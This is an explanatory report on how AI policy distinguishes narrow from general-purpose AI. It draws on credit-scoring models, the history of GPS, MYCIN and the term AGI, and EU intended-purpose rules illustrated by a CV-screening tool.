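# Narrow AI and general-purpose AI as categories in AI policy

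## How an AI system comes to have one task or many

AI policy commonly sorts systems into two categories. Narrow AI can do one task or a small set of related tasks, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI (GPAI) can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. One example is a chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about a photograph.

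Classifying AI systems as narrow or general-purpose matters because a law must specify what it applies to. A legislature can regulate how systems are used, for example by setting conditions for anyone who uses software of any kind to decide on loans. It can also regulate what a system can do, and those duties may apply before anyone has chosen a use for it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice of whether to regulate applications and their consequences or technical properties, such as the amount of computation used in training. For many systems, both approaches lead to the same classification. When they don't, the reason is usually how developers built the system and then offered it to others.

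### Training a model for one task

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, developed a model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. They built it from the public records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending company, and most of their steps are standard.

They began with about 396,000 loans from 2007 to 2016, each recorded as either "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off" (defaulted). This outcome is both the label and the target, which is what the model has to predict. The researchers then chose which facts to give the model. They removed five of the 26 columns, including the borrower's address and job title, and kept 21, including income, loan amount and the ratio of debt to income. They set aside a fifth of the loans as a test set and trained the model on the rest.

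They trained the model with LightGBM, a program that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They allowed up to 10,000 trees and stopped early once 100 more rounds brought no improvement. Training a model by comparing its predictions with known answers and adjusting it to reduce the difference is called supervised learning. The finished model takes in 21 values and returns one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the borrower will repay.

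The test set shows whether the model has picked up something that holds for new borrowers. Simple accuracy would mislead here: about 80 per cent of the loans ended in full repayment, so a model that predicted repayment every time would be right 80 per cent of the time and tell the lender nothing. AlMarri and colleagues therefore report a measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If *s* is the model's score, *R* a randomly drawn repaid loan and *D* a randomly drawn defaulted one, then, leaving ties aside,

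AUC = P(*s*(*R*) > *s*(*D*)).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. LightGBM reached 0.73.

The builder of a model that predicts loan default has to decide what counts as a default. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025) describes a model for mortgages from Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, in which a loan counts as a default once its delinquency code reaches 3 or more. A borrower who fell far behind and later paid everything back could count as a default under that rule and as a success in the LendingClub data. The two models therefore have different tasks, even though both "predict default". The tests also differ, since the mortgage model was trained on data from early 2019 and tested on data from early 2020, which is closer to a lender's real position than a random split of old loans.

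By the time such a model exists, its task is settled. Nobody can get the LendingClub model to summarise a letter or spot a forged payslip, since it accepts only those 21 values and returns only that one number. Wang and colleagues note that a new task usually means building a new model from scratch. (Engineers can sometimes carry part of an old model over to a related task with a little new data, but for predictions of this sort rebuilding tends to be easier.)

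The use of the number is much less settled. A lender can use it to accept or refuse an applicant, set an interest rate, or estimate losses across all its loans. Even a very narrow capability like this one can therefore serve more than one purpose.

### Training a model for many tasks

The developer of a general-purpose model starts without a task of this kind. The starting point is a very large and varied collection of text, often with images and audio, and the model trains by predicting some parts of the collection from other parts. Hide a word in "the borrower missed two ___ in a row" and the original sentence supplies the answer. No person has to label anything, hence the name self-supervised learning. In the common version for language models, the prediction concerns the next word (strictly the next token, a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers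 that determine its output, so as to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁).

In words, the model should give a high probability to whatever word actually came next.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-supervised training on text is technically still supervised training on a single task, with the text serving as both question and answer. The model gains breadth because filling gaps well in contracts, recipes, chemistry textbooks and computer programs requires an internal representation of language that is also useful for many other tasks. Wang and colleagues leave open whether that representation amounts to "meaning". They also observe that some developers use self-supervision to build systems for one specific task, so the training method alone does not make a model general.

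This first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computation. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Pretraining produces a base model, and researchers usually call a broadly adaptable model of this kind a "foundation model". Developers and users can then direct it to particular work in several ways.

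Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of data, which changes its weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer has verified as correct.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user describes the task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few worked examples. AlMarri and colleagues tried this on their loan problem with three small language models that they had not trained on the loan data. In the prompt, they listed the same 21 facts as names and values and asked for a probability of repayment and a brief explanation. The best of the three, Google's Gemma-2-9B, reached an AUC of 0.67, and the other two reached 0.65 and 0.61. All three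 did better than chance but worse than LightGBM, which reached 0.73.

Those were small models. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on records of credit-card clients. They trained a random forest (another method that combines many decision trees) on 24,000 clients and gave the language model only a paragraph of instructions and 12 labelled examples. On 2,000 further clients, the random forest scored 0.79 and the language model 0.72, a notably small gap given how few examples the language model had. The language model caught 47 per cent of the people who went on to default, against 37 per cent for the random forest, partly because it flagged more people overall. The gap may well be different in other cases, since the study used one data set and one language model, with its extended reasoning switched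 off.

The third way is to give the model tools. Developers can do this with software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model access to a web browser, a memory or a computer's files. A model equipped this way that pursues a goal over many steps, with little supervision, is an AI agent. Scaffolding can let the whole system do more tasks without any change to the model's weights.

The builder of the loan model chooses its task before training and sets it through the labels. A general-purpose model gets most of its tasks after pretraining, from whoever fine-tunes it, prompts it or gives it tools. These are often people other than the original developer, who may never learn what tasks they chose.

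Fine-tuning a general model for one job does not obviously make it narrow. Wang and colleagues still class a general-purpose model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned to make a single kind of prediction, on the grounds that it relies on the same internal representation and that fine-tuning modifies a working model instead of creating one. This is a sensible convention, but it does not establish how much of its other ability a particular model keeps after fine-tuning, which has to be tested.

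### From the model to the person who uses it

People almost always use AI models as part of a system. Bengio and colleagues use "model" for the trained component and "system" for one or more models combined with what makes them usable, such as an interface, filters, and access to data and tools. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The European Commission also considers agents to be systems, because they will usually have some form of interface.

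A system can use a narrow model and a broad one for the same decision. When Datta and Prahallad cut the prompt to the eight most informative facts and added the random forest's probability for each client, the language model's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act also defines the roles of provider and deployer, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces the definitions for companies that have to apply them. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

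For the loan model, this chain can be very short. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. If the bank hires an outside firm to build the system, the two will probably work together, and both will know what the model is for.

The chain tends to be longer with a general-purpose model. Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it. A second fine-tunes the model on financial documents, a third builds the result into a product that reads loan applications, and a bank buys the product. Only the third company and the bank need to know that the product concerns loans. Wang and colleagues call the second company an adapter and the third an integrator. The first company is the provider of the original model, the third is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, also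 stresses that the model and the system can have different providers.

### Capability is one thing and purpose another

"Narrow" describes a system's capability, which comes from training and from the tools around the model, while "fixed-purpose" describes a system that somebody has built and supplied for a stated use, which depends on the supplier. The EU AI Act uses a concept similar to the second, "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider has in mind for the system. The two properties are easy to confuse, and *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) equates them when it refers to "fixed purpose AI applications (also known as narrow AI)". Either property can occur without the other, so there are four combinations.

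| | Supplied for one use | Supplied for several uses, or for any |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow capability | A loan-default model that a lender uses to accept or refuse applicants | A speech-transcription model on sale for medical dictation, film subtitles and call-centre records |
| Broad capability | AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3 | ChatGPT, which people use for whatever they can describe in a message |

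The loan model is narrow and ChatGPT is general-purpose, whether they are sorted by capability or by purpose. For each of the other two systems, the category depends on which criterion is used.

A speech transcription system has one task, turning speech into text, even if customers in many industries buy it. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the European Commission's guidelines, gives transcription as an example of a task so narrow that a model limited to it does not count as general-purpose, even if training it took a great deal of computation.

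Uuk and colleagues themselves describe the reverse case, AI Dungeon. Its makers had customised GPT-3 for one purpose, interactive fantasy stories, and sincerely meant it to have only that use. But players typed their moves into an open text box, and some found that with the right wording they could get GPT-3 to do other things, because the model's other abilities were still accessible.

Much of this depended on the text box. Imagine instead a product in which Gemma-2-9B sits behind a form with 21 fields and sends back one probability. An applicant who fills in the form has no way to ask for a poem. The system is then practically as narrow as the LightGBM model, while the model inside it is as broad as ever, and the vendor could open up the rest by changing the interface. Whether such a product counts as narrow depends on whether one is asking about the model or the system, and a rule that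 says "AI" without choosing between them leaves the question open. (How broad a model must be to count as general-purpose is a separate dispute.)

### General-purpose does not mean AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much more demanding category than general-purpose AI, though the terms sound synonymous. Bengio and colleagues reserve "AGI" for hypothetical AI that does at least as well as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Their definition of general-purpose AI requires only that a model or system can perform a variety of tasks, with no comparison to people.

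Definitions of AGI vary, but several separate the range of tasks from the level of performance. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes an increasingly popular framework from Morris and colleagues that considers both how many tasks a system performs at some threshold relative to people and how well it performs each one. One definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) measures the spread of tasks an agent can solve separately from how difficult a task it can manage. A chess program that beats every grandmaster scores very high on difficulty but has almost no spread, so it is neither general-purpose nor AGI. A model that does fifty unrelated tasks at a beginner's standard is general-purpose but far from AGI. Bengio and colleagues list the image generator Midjourney as general-purpose AI, though nobody supposes it can match people across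 most intellectual work.

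## Where the terms narrow, weak, strong and general AI come from

Researchers were calling some programs "general" almost half a century before "narrow AI" became a common name for the others. A philosopher introduced "weak AI" and "strong AI" to discuss a separate question, whether a computer could have a mind. Policy documents now use all four terms, sometimes as if they marked points on one scale. Much of the resulting confusion can be resolved by looking at the argument in which each term was first used.

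### The General Problem Solver

In June 1959, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology presented a program they named the General Problem Solver (GPS). The magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed their paper the next month. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had found proofs in symbolic logic using heuristics (rules of thumb) closely tied to that subject. In GPS, they tried to separate the heuristics from any particular subject.

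GPS worked on problems that could be stated in terms of objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another. In chess, the positions are objects and the legal moves are operators. The program had a core of problem-solving methods, and its authors wrote a separate set of definitions for each subject. They called it "general" because the core stayed the same when the subject changed.

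GPS's main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an operator that affects that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new and ideally easier goal. Its developers gave the everyday example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes the next goal. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

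In one of their logic puzzles, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R" using only 12 rewriting rules. In symbols, it has to turn R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R.

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds R at the wrong end. A rule for swapping the two sides of an "and" gives (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.
2. The left part now has an "if … then" where the target has an "or". GPS tries a rule that changes connectives, but this rule needs an "or" to work on. Getting one would mean removing the very difference GPS is trying to remove, so it drops the attempt.
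3. Another rule turns A ⊃ B into ¬A ∨ B. With ¬P in the place of A, the two negations cancel, which leaves (P ∨ Q) · R.
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule also works on "or", and gives (Q ∨ P) · R, the target.

With new definitions, the same methods could prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of a solution. If every step offers ten choices, a nine-step solution is one of 10⁹ sequences. They therefore gave GPS a planning method, which removes detail from a problem, solves the simpler version and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. If a plan splits the nine steps into three groups of three, there are only 3 × 10³ sequences to search. But some plans can't be carried out, including the first one in their own example. They also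 expected that, beyond a point, most of the program's heuristics would have to be devoted to discovering special tricks for particular subjects, such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines". Still, they had "some hope" that GPS might manage everyday common-sense thinking.

The program never did solve problems in general. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, explained why in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986). He wrote that problems in general don't take the form of transforming one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge needed to solve them doesn't fit into rules for doing so. The logic puzzle's 12 rules cover every permitted move, but for the nursery school run somebody would have to tell the program that cars change distance, that flat batteries stop cars and that shops have telephones, and nobody knows where such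 a list would end.

McCarthy did credit GPS with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular subject, which made its method general. But what GPS could do in a subject depended on what people had written down about that subject, and this worked mostly for formal subjects. Newell spent much of his later career on the problem. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

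### Lighthill, Feigenbaum and the turn to expertise

The exponential growth that worried the GPS team also figured in the best-known early attack on the field, James Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence*. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist, for a survey to help the Council decide which AI projects to support. Lighthill presented the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The Council published it in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with replies from researchers, including Donald Michie, who led AI work at Edinburgh.

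Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the possibilities multiplied faster than any computer could search them. He thought more highly of computer models of the nervous system and of specialised programs into which people had built a great deal of their own experience. He had little hope for the general-purpose robots meant to link these two kinds of work. British support for AI research shrank in the following years, and historians usually attribute much of the decline to his report.

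In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar evidence. He had helped to build DENDRAL, a program that worked out molecular structures from mass spectrometer measurements. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that such programs get their power far more from the knowledge they contain than from their inference method. Builders who accepted this would gather knowledge from experts, such as chemists, instead of looking for better general methods. The resulting programs became known as expert systems.

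MYCIN, also from Stanford and among the best known, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, test results and suspected organisms, accepted single words or stock phrases as answers, then recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge was a set of rules, each specifying an action to take if the facts of the case matched a pattern. It could also explain its reasoning, so that the physician could decide whether to accept the advice.

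Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases, and the researchers wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student all prescribed from the same summaries, and the researchers added the treatment the hospital had actually given. Eight outside specialists then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

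| Prescriber | Verdicts of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (lowest to highest) | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the hospital gave | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
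| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty average was 55.5 per cent, so MYCIN scored higher than the specialists as a group. It beat the best of them by two verdicts out of 80, which is too little to call it the better prescriber. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample, and they had looked for hard cases instead of typical ones. The judges also often disagreed with one another. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, each time because it chose penicillin alone when many judges wanted a different drug or a combination. Still, it is impressive that a program performed as well as Stanford's infectious disease faculty in a blinded test.

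McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually can't detect when they have left it. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. A physician would know to treat the loss of fluid as well, and MYCIN worked reasonably well because its users supplied this kind of common sense.

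MYCIN had not yet gone into production use, and the experts McCarthy asked gave him different reasons. Some would have been happy to see it sold if someone kept its knowledge up to date. It had no information on Legionnaires' disease, for example, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it did not indicate its limits.

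MYCIN is narrow in capability and was built for a fixed purpose, so it belongs in the same category as the loan-default model. Its underlying software was less specialised. Its builders had a general framework, EMYCIN, to which other people could add rules about other subjects, and by the mid-1980s there were many such "shells". Like the General Problem Solver (GPS), a shell used one general mechanism with separate knowledge for each subject, and each finished product was still narrow.

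### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy made generality the theme of his 1971 Turing Award lecture but never wrote it up to his own satisfaction. He tried again in *Generality in artificial intelligence* (1987), where he called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program. Another was that nobody knew how to make a database of common-sense facts that any program could use.

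He wanted facts in a form that allowed more than one use. For example, a person who knows that two objects make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain a silence. A rule in a system like MYCIN captures a fact only as a step in one procedure.

In McCarthy's further example of canning, a program has a rule that a sealed container is sterile if nothing inside it is alive, and the fact that heat kills bacteria. A person would conclude that heating a sealed can sterilises it. A rule-based system like MYCIN can apply the rule only to particular, named bacteria, one at a time, so it cannot reason about all the bacteria in the can at once.

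Writing the facts in formal logic, as McCarthy preferred, has its own problem. "Birds can fly" needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and somebody can always think of another. He and others had developed forms of reasoning that assume things are normal unless there is information to the contrary. He thought these helped, but the general database "still seems elusive". He used "generality" here to mean knowledge that can serve purposes nobody had in mind when they recorded it. This is fairly close to breadth of capability, as described in the first section of this report, although general-purpose models later acquired that breadth by training on text, without a database of axioms.

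### Searle on weak and strong AI

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" introduced the distinction between weak and strong AI. Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because a researcher can write a theory of memory as a program and see how it behaves. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. Both terms referred to views about what programs can be or show, not to categories of product.

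Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out other shapes as directed, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the story is about. Searle argued that the man has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

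The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a second understanding might exist in the man without his knowing. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

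Searle's argument applies however large the rulebook is. If the man in the room also had rules for answering questions about tax law, chess openings and washing machine repair, he could answer them all without understanding any of his answers. Such a system would have broad capabilities, but Searle would still deny that it had a mind. If he is right, the same is true of a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code, which is general-purpose in the ordinary sense.

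On some views, a system that does only one task can also have a mind. Searle quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this absurd, but anyone who took it literally would have to accept that a machine with one task has a minimal mental life. How many tasks a system can do and whether it has a mind are therefore independent questions.

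### AGI, and a name for everything else

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud wanted to warn about future weapons and military competition. He used the phrase for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, could reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence wherever industrial or military operations needed it. Few people noticed the term at the time.

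The term "artificial general intelligence" came into use through a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was putting together in the early 2000s, about the field's original ambition of building a machine that could think about anything. His former colleague Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the title. *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, appeared in 2007. The term's promoters learned only later that Gubrud had used it before them.

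People who wanted a general machine also needed a word for what most of the field was doing. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, popularised "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where it covers systems that do particular tasks that once required human intelligence. Goertzel adopted the term and added a rough test, under which a system is narrow if people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it when the task or setting changes even a little. McCarthy had complained of much the same problem twenty years earlier.

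"Narrow AI" began as a contrast to general AI, and the people who spread the term were mainly interested in general AI. An engineer who built spam filters had little reason to call them narrow. The term grouped spam filters, chess programs and MYCIN together because they all lacked generality.

Because of this origin, the vocabulary covered only narrow AI and human-level general intelligence. It had no term for a system that handles hundreds of unrelated tasks, some well and some badly. This mattered little when Kurzweil was writing in 2005, because no such system existed. The language models of the 2020s fit neither category, so researchers and legislators eventually had to find other names for them, such as "foundation model".

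### How weak came to mean narrow

Kurzweil also used "strong AI", but for machines that match or exceed human intelligence. His usage concerns what a machine can do and leaves out Searle's question about understanding. Once "strong" meant human-level, "weak" came to mean everything below it, which was what "narrow" already meant. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig continued to explain something close to Searle's distinction for years, but many popular introductions treated "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms, as did a 2020 White House memorandum on AI regulation.

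A writer who defines "weak AI" as AI for specific tasks misleads nobody. Confusion arises when an argument switches between the two meanings. "It doesn't really understand anything, so it is only weak AI" may be true in Searle's sense, but it does not follow that the system has few uses or that its effects will stay within one industry. People make the reverse mistake when they take a model's growing list of tasks as evidence that it is becoming conscious. The word "weak" also has an everyday meaning that suggests poor performance.

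Deep Blue shows how much these meanings differ. In May 1997 the IBM computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second on custom chips, and it scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. It was narrow, since it only played chess, and it was also a fixed-purpose system. Searle would have considered it a machine without understanding, and few people would have disagreed, even though it was very strong at chess.

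DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify as narrow or general. Silver and colleagues (2018) described it as a "general" algorithm for learning games. It starts with the rules of a game and no examples of human play, and learns by playing against itself many times. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to choose a move. The network then trains on the results of these games. DeepMind used the same method to produce programs that beat leading specialist programs at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for its opponent, Stockfish.

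However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in chess positions and outputs chess moves, so, like Deep Blue, it cannot play Go. "AlphaZero" can therefore mean either a learning method that works for several games or a trained player that works for one. The method is more general than GPS in one respect, because the researchers supplied only the rules and left the program to discover the tricks of each game, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped GPS would eventually do. Its range is still much narrower than a language model's, because it needs a game with exact rules and a clear result, which tasks like loan applications and school runs lack.

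### The AI effect

Before Deep Blue, many people regarded chess as a test of intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. After Deep Blue won in 1997, people often said it had done so by brute calculation and wasn't really intelligent.

Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. This pattern is now usually called the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Route planning and reading printed text both began as AI research, but most people who use them today would just call them software.

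Researchers tend to describe this as unfair, and sometimes it is. If a critic names a test and then replaces it with a harder one when a machine passes, the critic's view has not been tested. But it was reasonable to change one's mind about chess in 1997. The belief in 1958 was that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play well. Deep Blue's win showed that this was false, because it had none of the common sense that McCarthy was asking for.

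The effect makes "intelligence" a poor basis for defining a category, since people can stop counting a program as AI even though its code hasn't changed. It also makes "narrow AI" seem like a permanent label for whatever machines can already do. Counting the tasks that a system can perform avoids part of this difficulty, because Deep Blue could perform exactly one task both before and after the match.

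## Intended purpose and the regulation of fixed-purpose systems

European Union product law already classified goods by the purpose their makers stated, so the EU could regulate narrow AI the same way, without defining intelligence or counting tasks. The European Commission proposed this in 2021. The method works best when a system has one stated use and can do little else, like the loan-default model or a tool that screens CVs.

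### Intended purpose in product law

EU product-safety law sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a product, and these often depend on the product's use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics used to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard to sell a geotextile for roads and another to sell it for dams, even if the fabric is the same.

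The maker's statement matters even more under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. *Intended purpose*, a guide to the Regulation, calls this the starting point for all decisions about a planned device. This purpose determines whether the product is a medical device and, if so, which of four classes it belongs to. A wristband that shows runners their pulse is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the maker advertises it as a way to detect an irregular heartbeat.

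A system's stated purpose also sets the standard for judging its performance. Boine and Rolnick cite the EU's regulation on laboratory tests, which defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims. A pregnancy test performs well if it detects pregnancy, even if it can't detect diabetes.

### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* brought this method to AI, with a definition that closely follows medical-device law. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including where and how people are supposed to use it. The evidence for that purpose is again the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

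The proposal banned a few practices and required some systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they were AI. Most of its duties concerned "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needed an outside safety check, or if its intended purpose appeared in an annex of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

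The annex had 21 entries. Boine and Rolnick classify 18 of them as concerning systems that help to determine whether someone gets a critical service or can exercise a right. For the other three (remote biometric identification, safety components in infrastructure, and deepfake detection), they answer "it depends".

None of these entries depends on how many tasks a system can do. A credit-scoring system was on the list whether it used a simple regression or a large neural network. The category was therefore one of purpose, though the typical examples were narrow in capability as well. (Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models later.)

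### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads applications for call-centre jobs and ranks them by how well they match the job description. The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The EU's 2024 AI Act kept the proposal's basic sequence, but lawmakers have postponed the duties for such tools to December 2027.

The company first states the tool's intended use, which might be that it "ranks applications for call-centre jobs to help recruiters decide whom to interview". It has to describe this use consistently in its instructions, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, warn that a disclaimer isn't enough if the overall presentation promotes a high-risk use. A company is still selling a recruitment tool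 if its terms of service exclude recruitment but its brochure shows a recruiter studying the "top 5 candidates".

The company then compares the stated use with the list. The employment entry covers systems for the "recruitment or selection" of people, so the tool is on it. Under the 2021 proposal, that would have settled the matter. The final Act also allows a provider to exempt a listed system that has only a minor part in the decision. The system must do one of four things:

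- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability. The ranking tool evaluates applicants and influences who gets an interview, so it does not qualify for the exemption. Adding a human reviewer would not change this, because under the draft guidelines human review does not alter a system's purpose. The Act also already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

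The European Commission also gives examples of similar tools that fall on the other side of the line.

| Tool | On the list of high-risk uses? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | Yes | Yes |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Yes | No, exempt as a minor task |
| Checks lawyers' bar membership against an official register | Yes | No, exempt as a minor task |
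| Advises applicants on adapting their own CVs to a vacancy | No | No |

The ranking tool and the CV adviser both compare a CV with a job description and could use the same model. The ranking tool gives the result to an employer choosing between people, while the CV adviser gives it to the applicant. A regulator who looked only at capability would have no reason to treat them differently.

Once the tool is high-risk, the company must manage risks throughout the tool's life, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and make sure that the tool keeps logs. It must also give employers usable instructions, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. How accurate and secure the tool must be depends on its purpose. Boine and Rolnick note that a hiring tool may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

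They also cite a rule that testing need not go beyond what the intended purpose requires. They suggest that checking a CV-screening tool for bias against protected groups might be enough. That seems too lenient, since a tool that ranked applicants at random would pass.

Finally, the company assesses whether the tool meets the requirements. For recruitment systems, it does this without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, enters the tool in an EU database and monitors it after sale. A small firm can afford this procedure, but it lets the company write the purpose, choose the tests and judge the results. The main check comes later, from national authorities that can inspect the tool and impose fines. According to the National Law Review, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

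### The American approach

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe how American regulators, for years before ChatGPT, applied existing sector rules to automated tools in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. These rules mostly govern the decision the tool supports. Employers who discriminate in hiring can be liable whether they relied on software, a paper test or a manager's hunch.

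The main precedent in employment, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), long predates commercial AI hiring tools. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination "disparate impact".

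A case about the CV tool would follow the same steps. A rejected applicant would have to show that the tool selects members of one group at a substantially lower rate. The employer could answer that the ranking is job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeded, the applicant could still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer had refused to adopt.

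Federal agencies introduced a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, this generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

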